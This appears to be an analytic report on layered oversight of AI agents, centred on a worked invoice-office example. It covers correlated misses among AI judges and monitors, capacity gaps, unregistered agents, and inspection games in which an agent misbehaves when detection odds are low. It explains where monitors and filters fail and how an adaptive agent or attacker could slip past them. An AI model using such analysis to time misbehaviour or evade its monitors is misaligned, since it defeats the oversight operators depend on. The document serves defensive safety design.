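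The correlation between pairs of judges is also not enough to determine why they fail together. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, showed that two different explanations fit the same data. One is a shared cause that makes every judge miss the same cases, about 4.6% of the total. The other is a range of difficulty, in which some cases are harder than others but none is certain to be missed by every judge. Under either explanation, two judges together miss about 4.9% of cases. Nine judges together would miss 4.6% if there is a shared cause, but 0.9% if there is a range of difficulty. An operator considering more monitors would need to test at least three together to find out which explanation is closer to the truth.

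### The highest possible joint miss rate

Whether or not the layers fail independently, the joint miss rate cannot exceed the smallest miss rate of any single layer, because an act that gets past every layer has also got past the best one.

In the worked example, logging, monitoring and audit count as one detection block that misses 22.7% of acts. The permission limits miss 50% and the sandbox misses 40%. Multiplying the three rates gives a risk of 0.045. If each rate is the share of all attempts that the layer would miss, the actual risk could be as high as 0.227, five times that product, or as low as zero. It would be zero if, for example, the prevention layers stopped every act that the detection block would have missed.

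The figure of 0.227 rests on the assumption that the monitor and the auditor fail independently on logged acts. Without that assumption, the bound is the monitor's miss rate over all acts, which is 0.24 including the 5% that have no record.

If the risk were at the bound of 0.227, everything that detection missed would also get past the permission limits and the sandbox. Removing either prevention layer would then leave the risk unchanged, whereas under independence it would at least double. Losing the whole detection block would raise the risk to at most 0.4, which is 1.8 times the bound, compared with a 4.4-fold increase under independence. An operator who has to guarantee a certain level of risk without knowing how the layers' failures are related can count only on the best layer.

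### A rule filter and four AI judges

Real layers are somewhere between independence and complete overlap. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested where they fall using 1,119 written examples of agent actions, 560 of them labeled as actions a safeguard should block. Four AI judges and a filter with 174 text-matching rules each gave a verdict on every action. The results differed sharply between two of the pairs of safeguards.

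| Pair | Miss rate of each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule filter and AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

Each of the two judges missed 59 actions. When one missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time, although it missed only about one in ten overall. The correlation between their misses was about 0.43. The rule filter missed 75 actions, and the judge paired with it missed seven of those, or 9%, close to its overall rate.

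Suppose the invoice office replaces its human auditor with an AI auditor that reads every record and, like the monitor, misses 20% of recorded misbehavior. If the monitor and the new auditor failed independently, the risk would fall from 0.045 to 0.018. If their failures had a correlation of 0.43, it would fall only to 0.031, about half the reduction the office would get with independent failures.

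The filter and the judges could also refer an action to a person, which the table counts as a catch. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions, so its miss rate was 1.4% if a person would have stopped all of them and 9.8% if a person would have stopped none. Yang reports every result both ways because the choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. In an office where nobody handles referrals, they should count as misses. Counted that way, the two judges in the table missed 6.3% together, compared with a prediction of 1.5%.

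Yang also calculates how many independent layers would let through as much as each combination did. On the stricter count, any two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and all four together to 1.65. The rule filter with one judge was equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. Judges from different companies did hardly better than judges from the same company. An OpenAI model and a DeepSeek model together were equivalent to only 1.26 layers.

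A layer's own catch rate is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds to the other layers. On the stricter count, adding the rule filter to three judges caught another 17 to 28 of the 560 actions, depending on which three judges were already in place, while adding a fourth judge caught another 0 to 13. An extra set of rules lowered the filter's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the judges had already caught all of the additional actions.

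Although the filter was independent, it missed 52.9% of the 87 dangerous actions in a collection about cloud computing and similar subjects, which its rules did not cover. It missed about 6% on the other two collections, but its developers had tuned it on one of them and added rules in response to the other. Even when two layers are independent, a filter that misses half of all dangerous actions will miss half of those the other layer misses. An invoice office that bought a filter designed for software developers might get a miss rate closer to 52.9% than to 6%.

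The study cannot fully explain why the judges miss the same actions. Actions that were also hard for other layers accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured difficulty. The rest might come from similarities between the models or from difficulty that the measure did not capture.

The good result for the filter and the judge is also uncertain. It is based on only seven cases that both layers missed, and a statistical test planned in advance did not establish that they fail independently. Yang concludes only that the study detected no dependence. The filter and all three collections come from Yang's own project. On another team's collection of risky code, where every layer missed most cases, the misses of the filter and judge pairs were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

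No one adapted the actions to get past the layers, either. Yang warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, and could then concentrate on fooling the judge. An agent that tries another route after each block might also find an action the rules miss, even without an attacker. So although the two layers failed almost independently on a fixed list of actions, they may not do so in use.

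### An auditor with the same weaknesses

Ghanem and Al-Bander use the beta factor to calculate how much a second AI agent adds to an audit of the first. In their example, which is similar to the invoice office, an agent matches invoices with orders and receipts, and an internal audit team has a second agent repeat the checks. The second agent uses the same family of AI models as the first and relies on logs kept by the first agent's provider.

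Their model works like a shock that hits both agents at once. With some probability, a component they share makes both miss a fault. Otherwise each misses it independently. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that each agent misses 10% of faults and that the shared shock accounts for 90% of those misses. Both agents therefore miss 9% of all faults for the same reason, and each misses about 1.1% of the rest by chance. Given that the first agent has missed a fault, the second catches it only 9.9% of the time. They also assume that the team reports 60% of what the second agent catches, which leaves

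0.6 × 9.9% = 5.9%

of the faults that the first agent missed.

Even this small share applies only to faults that pass what Ghanem and Al-Bander call an evidence gate, which sets the probability of detection to zero if the auditor's records could not reveal the fault. Ordinary logs are enough to reveal a duplicate invoice or a planted instruction that suppresses a warning. But they assume that detecting a log the operator rewrote afterwards, or secret coordination between the two agents, requires records that nobody can alter unnoticed. In their example, the audit therefore finds none of the faults in two of the four categories.

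The gate resembles the logging branch in the agent model, but it also accounts for falsified records. The zeros follow from how the gate works, so they are only as sound as the judgment about which records each kind of fault requires.

The chance of catching a fault that the first agent missed rises from 9.9% to 50.9% when the auditing model comes from a different family and supplier. Changing the audit team has much less effect. An outside firm using the same model family would find 8.9% of the faults that pass the gate, compared with 5.9% for the internal team. On these assumptions, an office with money for only one change would do better to replace the auditing model than the audit team.

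Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that they assumed these parameters and did not measure them. The 5.9% figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% as they vary the shared proportion between 80% and 95% and the reporting probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The calculation also leaves out anything the human auditors would find on their own, so it applies poorly to an audit team that reads records without the second agent's help. Yang's judges were less alike than the agents in this example. When one of the two judges in the table missed an action, the other caught it about half the time.

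Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to methods for training AI models to behave well. Ten methods that each fail with probability 0.1 would all fail together with a probability of one in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one in ten if they were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai assess seven methods against seven conditions that could make a method fail. Three methods that developers can readily apply to current models (training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one) share almost all of their failure conditions because they rely on much the same training process.

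Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they base it on argument rather than measured failures. Their comparison identifies where dependence between methods is likely but not how strong it is, because two methods may be vulnerable to the same condition and still fail at different times.

### A cause that disables all five layers

The worked example can include a shared cause directly. Suppose that some condition disables all five layers at once, and that it is present for a fraction *c* of attempts. While it is present, every attempt becomes an unnoticed completed act. The rest of the time the layers work as before, so the risk is

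*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.045

With *c* at 0.1, the risk rises from 0.045 to 0.141. The table repeats the removal calculation for several assumed values of *c*. Each missing-layer column shows the factor by which removing that layer multiplies the risk.

| Probability of shared cause | Risk with all layers | Missing logging | Missing monitoring | Missing sandbox | Missing permission limits | Missing human audit |
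|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.055 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.141 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.523 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

At 0.1, no layer exceeds 2, the threshold nuclear analysts often use for significance, because logging is 1.99 before rounding. At 0.5, losing any one layer barely changes the ratio. An official who saw only the bottom row might conclude that the office could drop its most expensive layer.

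The ratios fall because the shared cause adds the same amount to the risk with and without the missing layer. The monitor is useless while the cause is present, so losing it matters only the rest of the time. Without a shared cause, losing the monitor adds 141 unnoticed acts per 1,000 attempts. With the shared cause at 0.1, it adds 127. The monitor is nearly as useful as before, but even with it in place, the office now has 141 unnoticed acts instead of 45. The number of extra unnoticed acts is therefore a better basis than the ratio for deciding whether to keep a layer.

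The office would gain more by dealing with the shared cause than by improving any single layer. A perfect monitor that was still vulnerable to the shared cause would lower the risk from 0.141 to 0.109. Halving the probability of the shared cause would lower the risk to 0.093, and removing the cause would return it to 0.045.

About half of the rise from 0.045 to 0.141 comes from the layers failing at the same time. The rest comes from the shared cause lowering each layer's average catch rate. A monitor that catches 80% when it works, but catches nothing a tenth of the time, catches 72% on average. The average falls to 45% for the permission limits, 54% for the sandbox, 85.5% for the log and 6.3% for the audit. If five separate causes lowered the rates to these averages, and the layers failed independently, the risk would be 0.093, about halfway between 0.045 and 0.141.

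The same shared cause produces a different beta factor for each layer. It accounts for 36% of the monitor's misses but 69% of the log's, because the log seldom fails for any other reason. A very reliable layer can therefore have a high beta factor, and further work on its other faults would do little good.

An office that tested each layer separately over several months would get the lower averages, multiply them and report a risk of 0.093, about a third below the true risk. Testing the layers together would avoid this error. Yang recommends choosing layers that work by different mechanisms and then testing them as a set. The invoice office could stage forbidden acts with every layer switched on and count how many nobody stopped or noticed. With 50 acts, it should expect to miss about two if the risk is 0.045 and about seven if it is 0.141.

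The timing of the tests also matters. If the shared cause lasts for whole days and is present on one day in ten, an office that stages all 50 acts on a single day has a 90% chance of seeing no sign of it. Staging ten acts on each of five days would reduce that chance to 59%, and staging one act on each of 50 days would reduce it to about 0.5%.

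## Why gaps coincide where the operator has little capacity

An office with one technician may have all five layers but run none of them well. If the technician leaves, the sandbox's list of permitted addresses goes out of date, alerts pile up and the audits stop. The staff shortage is a shared cause of these failures, and similar shortages can leave many offices with several weak or missing layers at once.

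### What each layer needs

A low-capacity operator lacks the staff, money or skill to run each layer separately. Checking whether an operator has the resources each layer needs is more useful than looking at its country's income. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, found a "cybercapacity gap" in skills, staffing, equipment and funding in many countries and in every regional group, according to Telecom Review. A town council in a rich country can lack resources that a tax authority in a poor country has.

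| Layer | What it needs | Sign of a shortage in the invoice office |
|---|---|---|
| Permission limits | Authority over accounts, and skill to decide what the task requires | The agent works under an official's own login |
| Sandbox | Skill to set it up and keep its rules current | Staff switch it off when it interrupts ordinary work |
| Logging | Storage, and someone to connect each channel | New entries overwrite the old ones after a few weeks |
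| Monitoring | Software, and people to read the alerts | Alerts go to a mailbox nobody opens |
| Human audit | Time from someone who knows the work | Nobody reads the records until something goes wrong |

Authority is easy to overlook because it costs no money. A technician may know that the agent's account has too many rights but be unable to reduce them because another department owns the payment system.

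### From scarce resources to missing layers

The case for expecting gaps to coincide has four steps:

1. Each layer needs staff, skill, storage, authority or money, both to set up and to keep running.
2. A low-capacity operator draws these from one small pool, sometimes a single person.
3. Its layers therefore tend to be missing or neglected together.
4. Multiplying the layers' average miss rates, as if gaps fell at random, therefore understates the risk.

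The conclusion matters mainly to someone who knows only averages, such as a ministry that supervises 200 offices and knows what share of them has each layer. An official who knows which layers a particular office lacks can enter zeros for those layers in the formula without knowing why they are missing.

Safeguards differ a lot in the resources they need. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an official UK survey, covered 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities. Of the businesses, 81% had up-to-date malware protection and 74% backed up their data to a cloud service, both of which run mostly by themselves once installed. Only about a third monitored what users did, and 34% had a policy of applying security updates within 14 days. A lack of resources therefore limits monitoring and audit more than it limits a layer that comes switched on with the software.

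In a very small firm, the person who would have to read the agent's alerts is probably also running the company. When the survey's interviewers asked for the person most responsible for cybersecurity, businesses with fewer than ten employees most often put forward the chief executive (22%), another senior manager (18%) or the owner (16%), and only 3% put forward someone in an IT role. Businesses with at least 250 employees put forward an IT director in 26% of cases and an IT manager, technician or administrator in another 13%.

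Hiring outside help gives a small operator more people to draw on. DSIT found that 44% of the smallest businesses and 64% of those with 10 to 49 employees had an external cybersecurity provider, and small teams valued having someone on duty outside working hours. But if one provider sets the permissions, keeps the log and watches the alerts, its mistakes can affect all three. Few clients would find out, since only 12% of the smallest businesses and 22% of those with 10 to 49 employees review the risks their suppliers pose.

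### Gaps in the same organizations

The UK survey allows a direct test of whether the same organizations tend to lack several controls. It uses one control to represent each of the five technical areas in the government's Cyber Essentials scheme: firewalls, secured devices, restricted administrator rights, malware protection and prompt updates. The table compares the share of organizations that had all five controls with the share expected if the controls were independent, and with the highest possible share, which is the share that had the least common control.

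| Organizations | All five controls, if independent | All five, observed | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All businesses | 9% | 24% | 34% |
| Charities | 1.5% | 13% | 20% |
| Businesses with 250 or more employees | 55% | 70% | 73% |

In every row, the observed share is well over halfway from the share expected if controls were independent to the share expected if they overlapped completely. A certificate that requires all five controls would produce some overlap even if resources played no part, but only 5% of businesses reported holding one, too few to explain most of the difference between 9% and 24%. It may explain much more among large businesses, 35% of which held it. Controls overlapped more than expected under independence even among large businesses, so small size is not the only reason that controls cluster. How seriously managers take the subject may be another.

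DSIT also counted actions in the ten areas of another piece of government guidance, such as training, incident plans and monitoring. About 6% of businesses and 20% of charities had taken none of the key actions. If action in each area had been independent of action in the others, the shares would have been about 0.1% and 1%. Some of the areas overlap, which exaggerates the contrast, but probably not by enough to explain a difference this large.

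Spain's statistics institute, INE, publishes similar data by size of firm.

| Security measure | Firms with 10–49 employees | Firms with 250 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Strong passwords | 90% | 99% |
| Network access control | 66% | 95% |
| System that monitors for suspicious activity | 34% | 82% |
| Log files kept for analysis after an incident | 31% | 84% |
| Security testing | 30% | 81% |

Smaller firms trail large firms most on records, monitoring and tests, and least on passwords. The shares of smaller firms with a monitoring system and with usable logs add up to only 66%, so at least a third have neither. At most 16% of large firms lack both. The percentages appear to leave out firms with no security measures at all, which would make the true gap somewhat wider.

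None of these controls is specific to AI agents. An office that keeps no logs of its network seems unlikely to keep good logs of its agent's activity, but neither survey tested that.

Evidence about governments is more indirect. ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024) scored 194 countries and found that 139 had an active national team for responding to computer incidents, which leaves 55 without one. Most countries scored highest on laws, while the average country scored lowest on technical measures and on developing skills. A shortage of specialists would produce this pattern, because a country can pass a law with few specialists but needs them every day to run a response team. IT-Online reports that landlocked developing countries and small island states still face limits on resources and capacity, but that the average least developed country has reached the level many other developing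 countries had in 2021.

The index measures what countries have committed to, and according to its foreword, the next step is to make those efforts effective. Readers can use it to identify governments that are likely to have little capacity, but not to find out which control layers a particular ministry has around an agent.

### One reader for 100 alerts

A layer can be present and still reduce the risk only slightly. Suppose the invoice office's monitor raises 100 alerts a day, the one employee assigned to them can read 20, and an unread alert counts as a miss. If forbidden acts are as common among the unread alerts as among the read ones, the monitor's catch rate falls from the assumed 80% to a fifth of that, or 16%, although the supplier's tests would still show 80%. The risk rises from 0.045 to 0.158, close to the 0.187 of an office with no monitoring.

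| Arrangement | Monitor's catch rate | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Staff read all 100 alerts | 80% | 0.045 |
| Two employees read 40 | 32% | 0.130 |
| One employee reads 20 from a monitor that flags 95% | 19% | 0.153 |
| One employee reads 20 | 16% | 0.158 |
| No monitoring | 0% | 0.187 |

A better monitor would help little here because most of its alerts go unread. Buying one that flags 95% of recorded acts would lower the risk by 0.005, while hiring a second reader would lower it by 0.028. The employee cannot catch up later, because the backlog grows by 80 alerts a day and reaches 20,000 after 250 working days.

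When an operator has few people to read alerts, a monitor that raises fewer false alarms may help more, even if it misses more misbehavior. Anthropic's classifier, described earlier, raises far fewer false alarms when it uses both stages than when it uses only the quick first stage, but it also misses more. If the invoice agent took 1,000 actions a day, the quick stage would produce about 85 false alarms and the full classifier about four. An employee who could read 20 alerts a day, chosen at random, would learn of about 22% of the forbidden acts with the quick stage and 83% with the full classifier. An office with enough staff to read every alert would learn of more forbidden acts with the quick stage, because it misses fewer.

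The same employee may also be the auditor. If the alerts take up all the time meant for the audit, the risk rises from 0.158 to 0.170.

### Agents that nobody registered

Sometimes no layer covers an agent because the people who run the layers don't know it exists. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) examines agents that employees run on office computers without approval. An official at the invoice office could write a few dozen lines of code that call a language model and process invoices under the official's own login. Because the script has no installer, the office's software inventory would miss it. A network monitor would show an encrypted connection to some service, but not which program opened it. If the model ran on the official's own computer, there would be no such connection.

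Unapproved use of AI is common. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 global study in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing their AI use. In an IBM study they also cite, only 37% of organizations that had suffered a breach had policies for managing AI or detecting unapproved use. Much of the unapproved use involved people typing into chatbots, so the figures are weak evidence of how many unregistered agents there are.

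Canale and Soulis wrote a free program that searches Windows computers for agents every hour. They tested it five times on one workstation with 12 agents built for the purpose, and it found each agent in most of the runs. Two simpler rules, which looked only at how programs behaved, also flagged harmless programs that behaved like agents. The new detector flagged none of those because it also checks which outside service a program connects to.

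An agent that worked only now and then appeared in about one scan in three. If the scans were independent, eight in a working day would find such an agent 96% of the time. But the detector missed agents that ran only briefly, and someone still has to install it and decide what to do about the agents it finds.

In the model, unregistered agents raise the average risk in the same way as the shared cause in the previous section, to 0.141 if one attempt in ten comes from them. No improvement to the layers around the registered agents can then bring the average below 0.1. Large organizations also have unregistered agents, probably more of them, but they can spare more people to look for them.

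### The Bangladesh Bank theft

The 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank is a well-known case of several gaps at one institution, though no AI agent took part. In February of that year, thieves used the bank's own credentials for SWIFT, the network that banks use for payment messages, to try to take about $1 billion from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Finextra reports that they got more than $80 million.

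Mohammad Shah Alam, a Bangladesh police investigator, said the bank had no firewall and had connected its SWIFT computers through second-hand $10 switches, according to Fortune's *How Hackers May Have Pulled Off the $81 Million Bangladesh Central Bank* (2016). A firewall restricts which connections can reach a computer, so its absence resembles a missing sandbox. Alam also said the cheap switches made it hard to work out what the hackers had done, according to The Daily Star's *Bangladesh Bank exposed to hackers by cheap switches, no firewall*. The poor equipment that made it easier to break in therefore also made the break-in harder to reconstruct.

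An outside organization might have made up for these gaps. According to Fortune (2016), the police blamed both the bank and SWIFT, and said they had found no evidence that SWIFT had warned the bank about the weaknesses before the theft. Luck helped the bank more, because the thieves made a spelling error in the transfers that greatly reduced the amount they got away with, according to CIO Dive.

The central bank had a billion dollars in one account and could certainly have afforded better switches, which cost several hundred dollars or more. It was probably shorter of skill, attention or authority than of money, so a definition of low capacity based only on budgets would have excluded it. The account of the gaps comes mainly from one police officer, who gave it before the forensic work was finished.

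### Fourteen months in Albania

In July 2022, human attackers working for the Iranian state used ransomware and disk-wiping software to disable Albanian government websites and services. According to CISA's *Iranian State Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against the Government of Albania* (2022), the attackers had entered the network about 14 months earlier and periodically copied email from it.

CISA reports how long the attackers had access, which is not quite the same as how long they went unnoticed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Iranian Hackers Hid in Albanian Networks for Over a Year* describes them as undetected for the whole period. That is a reasonable reading, since they kept their access until they chose to destroy things, but someone in the government may have seen a warning and not acted on it.

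The attackers got in around May 2021 through a known flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. The Record's *Iranian hackers spent 14 months in Albanian gov’t network before launching ransomware* notes that security agencies had listed the flaw among the most exploited of 2020. The attackers stole email throughout 2021, and by May 2022 they were collecting passwords across government networks. An update would have fixed the flaw, and monitoring could have detected the attackers at any time in more than a year of activity. Both safeguards apparently failed, which would be expected if the same few people handled updates and monitoring, but the published timeline does not give the reason.

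*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers intrusions that the security company Mandiant investigated in 2025. The median intrusion went undetected for 14 days, and the median espionage case for 122 days. Albania's 14 months were about three and a half times the espionage median. However, these medians cannot show whether intrusions generally last longer where capacity is low, because they are global and organizations that call in Mandiant can usually pay for help.

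Intrusions can last a long time at wealthy organizations too. Mandiant attributes much of the recent rise in the median to attackers who hide in devices at the edge of a network, which often lack standard monitoring data. Kutscher reports that some stay for nearly 400 days, while a common policy is to keep logs for 90 days. Under that policy, the Albanian government's record of the break-in would have been deleted about 11 months before the attack.

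Both cases are well known because they ended badly. A ministry with the same gaps but no intruder would not have made the news, so the two cases show how gaps can coincide but not how often they do.

### Scattered and clustered gaps

Suppose a government supervises many agent deployments, and each of the five layers is absent from 30% of them. In a scattered group, each layer is absent independently of the others. In a clustered group, the same 30% of deployments lack all five layers, and the other 70% have them all. The table uses the teaching values and assumes every deployment has the same number of attempts.

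| | Scattered gaps | Clustered gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments with all five layers | 17% | 70% |
| Deployments with no layers | 0.24% | 30% |
| Median risk | 0.187 | 0.045 |
| Average risk | 0.231 | 0.332 |
| Share of unnoticed acts in the riskiest 30% of deployments | 64% | 90% |

An official who knew only that each layer was missing 30% of the time and assumed the gaps were scattered would expect an average risk of 0.231. If the gaps were clustered, the average would be 0.332, about 43% higher. The share of deployments with no protection would grow more than a hundredfold, so clustering concentrates the risk much more than it raises the average. The median deployment is safer in the clustered group, and an inspector who visited a few offices there could easily be reassured.

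The average rises by only 43% partly because some clustering reduces risk. Logging and monitoring work only together, so scattered gaps leave many offices with a log that no monitor reads or a monitor with no log. If logging, monitoring and audit were always absent from the same deployments, but the gaps in the prevention layers stayed scattered, the average would fall from 0.231 to 0.173. The increase comes from the deployments where prevention and detection are both missing. Multiplying average rates therefore understates the risk when a shortage affects both kinds of layer, as the argument from low capacity predicts, but can overstate it when only the detection gaps cluster.

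Real deployments probably fall between the two groups, as the UK figures did. The difference still matters for policy, because several weak layers make a strong defense only if an office that lacks one layer has others.

Suppose the government then pays for better monitors, which report 95% of recorded acts instead of 80%. In the clustered group, the average risk falls only from 0.332 to 0.313. Only the 70% of deployments that already had a risk of 0.045 benefit, since the others have no monitor to improve. In the scattered group, the same program would lower the average from 0.231 to 0.206.

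### A layer from outside

A layer run by another organization can cover deployments that have none of their own. If an outside layer caught half of the misbehavior that would otherwise go undetected, the average in the clustered group would fall from 0.332 to 0.166. Most of this reduction doesn't depend on the outside layer being independent of the others. Even if it caught nothing that the well-equipped offices' own layers missed, the average would fall to 0.182, because the unprotected offices have no layers for it to overlap with.

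The provider of a hosted model is an obvious candidate because the agent's requests all pass through its computers, where it can review them without any work by the office. However, the provider sees only what the agent sends and receives, and doesn't know the office's rules. A payment to a new supplier may look the same to the provider whether or not an official approved the payment. The figure of one half, which is an assumption like the other teaching values, may therefore be too high for misbehavior that consists of ordinary actions taken without permission.

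It also matters whether the provider blocks an act or only reports it, because a report helps only if someone reads it. If the unprotected offices read only a fifth of the provider's alerts, the average would fall to 0.286 instead of 0.166. An operator with few staff therefore benefits much more from an outside layer that stops an act than from one that sends an email about it, although someone still has to lift a mistaken block.

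An office loses the provider's monitoring if it runs the model itself. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model for others to download, and Canale and Soulis point out that common programs run such models on a local computer with no outside traffic. No provider can then see what the agent does. Several companies also host open-weight models on their own servers and could monitor them there, so using an open-weight model doesn't necessarily mean losing this layer. A ministry may have good reasons to run a model itself, such as keeping citizens' data in the country, but it then gives up an outside check and needs more capacity of its own.

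Intermediaries can weaken the layer even for hosted models. Some services resell many providers' models through one connection, and others forward requests from an unrelated address. A provider that receives requests this way may not be able to tell which office sent them, so it could refuse a request but might not know whom to warn.

Organizations that receive the agent's actions can help regardless of the model. For example, the invoice office's bank could hold every first payment to a new account for a day. Outsiders already notice many incidents in ordinary security. Only 52% of the organizations in Kutscher's cases found the first evidence themselves, though the other 48% include cases in which the attackers announced themselves, such as with a ransom demand. The Bangladesh case shows that an outsider well placed to warn may not do so unless that is clearly its job.

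Training is a slower alternative. ITU reports that one of its projects gave 32 least developed countries and six small island states specialized training, fellowships and access to tools. This gives operators more skills to draw on, so it could improve several layers at once, but trained people may leave for better-paid work.

A ready-made safeguard may be the easiest solution. If the unprotected deployments in the clustered group had a sandbox that was on by default and stopped the assumed 60%, the average risk would fall to 0.152. That is lower than with an outside layer for every deployment, and no one would have to read anything. The sandbox would have to suit ordinary work well enough that staff left it on.

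### When a small operator is safer

Small operators may give their agents less to do. DSIT found that 21% of all businesses had adopted some AI tools, compared with 45% of large ones. An agent that can only read invoices and draft replies cannot make an unauthorized payment, even if monitoring is poor. Narrow access is a permission limit that takes little effort to maintain.

In the model, an office with one reader for 100 alerts has a 0.158 risk of an unnoticed act per attempt. To have no more unnoticed acts than a fully protected office, its agent would have to make fewer than about 29% as many attempts as the protected office's agent. An agent with no layers around it would have to make fewer than one attempt for every 22. A modest difference in use could therefore make up for an overloaded monitor, but hardly for the absence of all layers.

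Small operators do not always restrict access, either. In the UK survey, 73% of all businesses limited administrator rights to specific users, compared with 96% of large ones. An agent usually has the rights of the person who starts it, and in a firm of five people that may be the owner, who has unrestricted access. Of the businesses that were using AI, adopting it or considering it, only 24% had any security practices for it.

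Smaller organizations also report fewer incidents. In Spain, 14% of firms with 10 to 49 employees had experienced a security incident, against 36% of the largest, according to INE, and the UK survey shows a similar pattern. Much of the difference may be real, because smaller firms have fewer computers and accounts to attack. But they are also less likely to have the monitoring and logs that reveal an incident, and DSIT warns that its figures omit breaches nobody identified. The surveys therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from small firms having fewer incidents and how much from their noticing fewer.

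A better objection is that a simple deployment is easier to watch. If the invoice agent handled ten invoices a day, one official could read every record. At the assumed recognition rate of 70%, the risk with no monitor would be 0.067, compared with 0.158 for the office with the overloaded monitor. The official might also know every supplier and recognize a false payment that an outside auditor would miss.

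A small office with a small agent may therefore have enough capacity, meaning enough people for the layers it needs. That can change quickly, because adding an agent usually takes less time and money than adding an employee. An office whose agent raises 20 alerts a day needs only one reader to keep its risk at 0.045. If it adds four more agents like the first and hires nobody, the same employee receives 100 alerts a day, and the risk rises to 0.158.

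## When the agent's behavior depends on the layers

Every calculation so far removes a layer and assumes that the agent makes the same number of attempts and the remaining layers catch the same share of what reaches them. These assumptions may be wrong for an agent whose behavior depends on how likely someone is to notice. They are reasonable for a pump, which doesn't fail more often because its backup is out for repair.

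### Error and deliberate misbehavior

Some misbehavior is accidental. The invoice agent may misread a date and try to release a payment early, and it would do so whether or not anybody read the log. In this model, misbehavior is deliberate if the agent would attempt less of it when the chance of being caught was higher. An agent can meet this definition without having intentions in the human sense.

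Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, makes a similar distinction for arms control. One type of treaty partner always complies, another always violates, and a third would like to violate but complies if inspection is good enough. An agent that makes errors resembles the partner that always violates, because the layers can catch its misbehavior but can't discourage it.

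An operator seldom knows whether its agent is deterrable, so Weissenberger gives each type a probability. If the partner is likely enough to be deterrable, the inspector should set the system to deter violations. Otherwise, the inspector should treat violations as events with fixed probabilities, as in the agent model so far.

### The inspection game

Game theorists call this kind of problem an inspection game. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) studies an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons from an assembly line or possible nuclear tests. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later work, which extends to accounting, insurance and environmental monitoring.

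Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a version small enough to solve by hand. The inspected party gets 0 for complying, gains *d* from an undetected violation and loses *b* from a detected one. If the chance of detection is *c*, a violation is worth on average

*d*(1 − *c*) − *bc*

and complying is better whenever *c* is greater than *d*/(*d* + *b*).

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the invoice agent gains 1 if its misbehavior goes unnoticed and loses 9 if someone catches it. The agent then gains on average from misbehaving only when the chance of being caught is below 10%. The table applies this threshold to acts that the log records, in an office where the audit is the only detection layer.

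| Records the auditor reads | Chance of being caught | Average value of misbehaving |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | +0.30 |
| 15% | 10.5% | −0.05 |
| 20% | 14% | −0.40 |

The present audit doesn't deter the agent from misbehaving, but reading 50% more records would, by a narrow margin. If the agent can't tell which acts the log will miss, the 5% of acts that go unrecorded lower its chance of being caught from 10.5% to just under 10%, and misbehaving is worthwhile for it again. Reading 16% of the records would restore deterrence.

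In an office without a monitor, raising the share of records read from 10% to 16% reduces an error-prone agent's unnoticed errors from 187 to 179 per 1,000 attempts. If the attempts were all deliberate and the agent responded exactly as the game assumes, the same increase would deter all of them.

Weissenberger warns that the inspector's results drop abruptly where deterrence fails, so a small mistake in setting the system can greatly worsen them. He therefore considers some extra margin natural. For example, if the invoice agent lost 8 instead of 9 when caught, the threshold would be 11.1%, and a 10.5% chance of being caught would not deter it.

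False alarms raise the threshold too, because they make complying less attractive. Suppose the office wrongly penalizes a well-behaved agent 2% of the time, and each wrongful penalty lowers the agent's payoff by 5. The average payoff from complying is then −0.1 instead of 0, so the chance of being caught has to exceed 11%.

### Audits that stop when nothing turns up

If an audit deters an agent from misbehaving, the auditor will find only unintentional errors. A manager may then conclude that the audit is a waste of money and cut it. After that, the agent would again benefit from misbehaving.

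Avenhaus finds this cycle in ticket checks on public transportation. If nobody checks, passengers stop paying, and if everyone pays, the checks cost more than they bring in. In the game's solution, inspectors check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, so a fine of 20 times the fare requires checks on one passenger in 20. The share of passengers who don't pay equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, so some evasion continues even when both sides choose as well as they can. Avenhaus notes that passengers who forget their monthly tickets don't change the results much.

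Munich's inspectors checked passengers about as often as recommended, yet the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. One reason Avenhaus gives is that regular fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors before any checks began. An audit of the invoice agent would similarly lose deterrent value if it always took place in the last week of the quarter.

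The inspector can escape the cycle by committing to a random schedule of checks. In Dresher's game, the inspector has a few inspections to spread over a larger number of periods, and the other side can count them as they happen. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends the game to allow more than one violation, with gains that can differ each time. If the inspector commits to the right random schedule, the other side complies as long as any inspections remain.

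Take two quarters and one inspection that catches any violation in progress, with the same gain of 1 and loss of 9. Von Stengel's formula tells the inspector to use the inspection in the first quarter with probability 1/11, and otherwise to save it for the second. Violating in the first quarter is then worth

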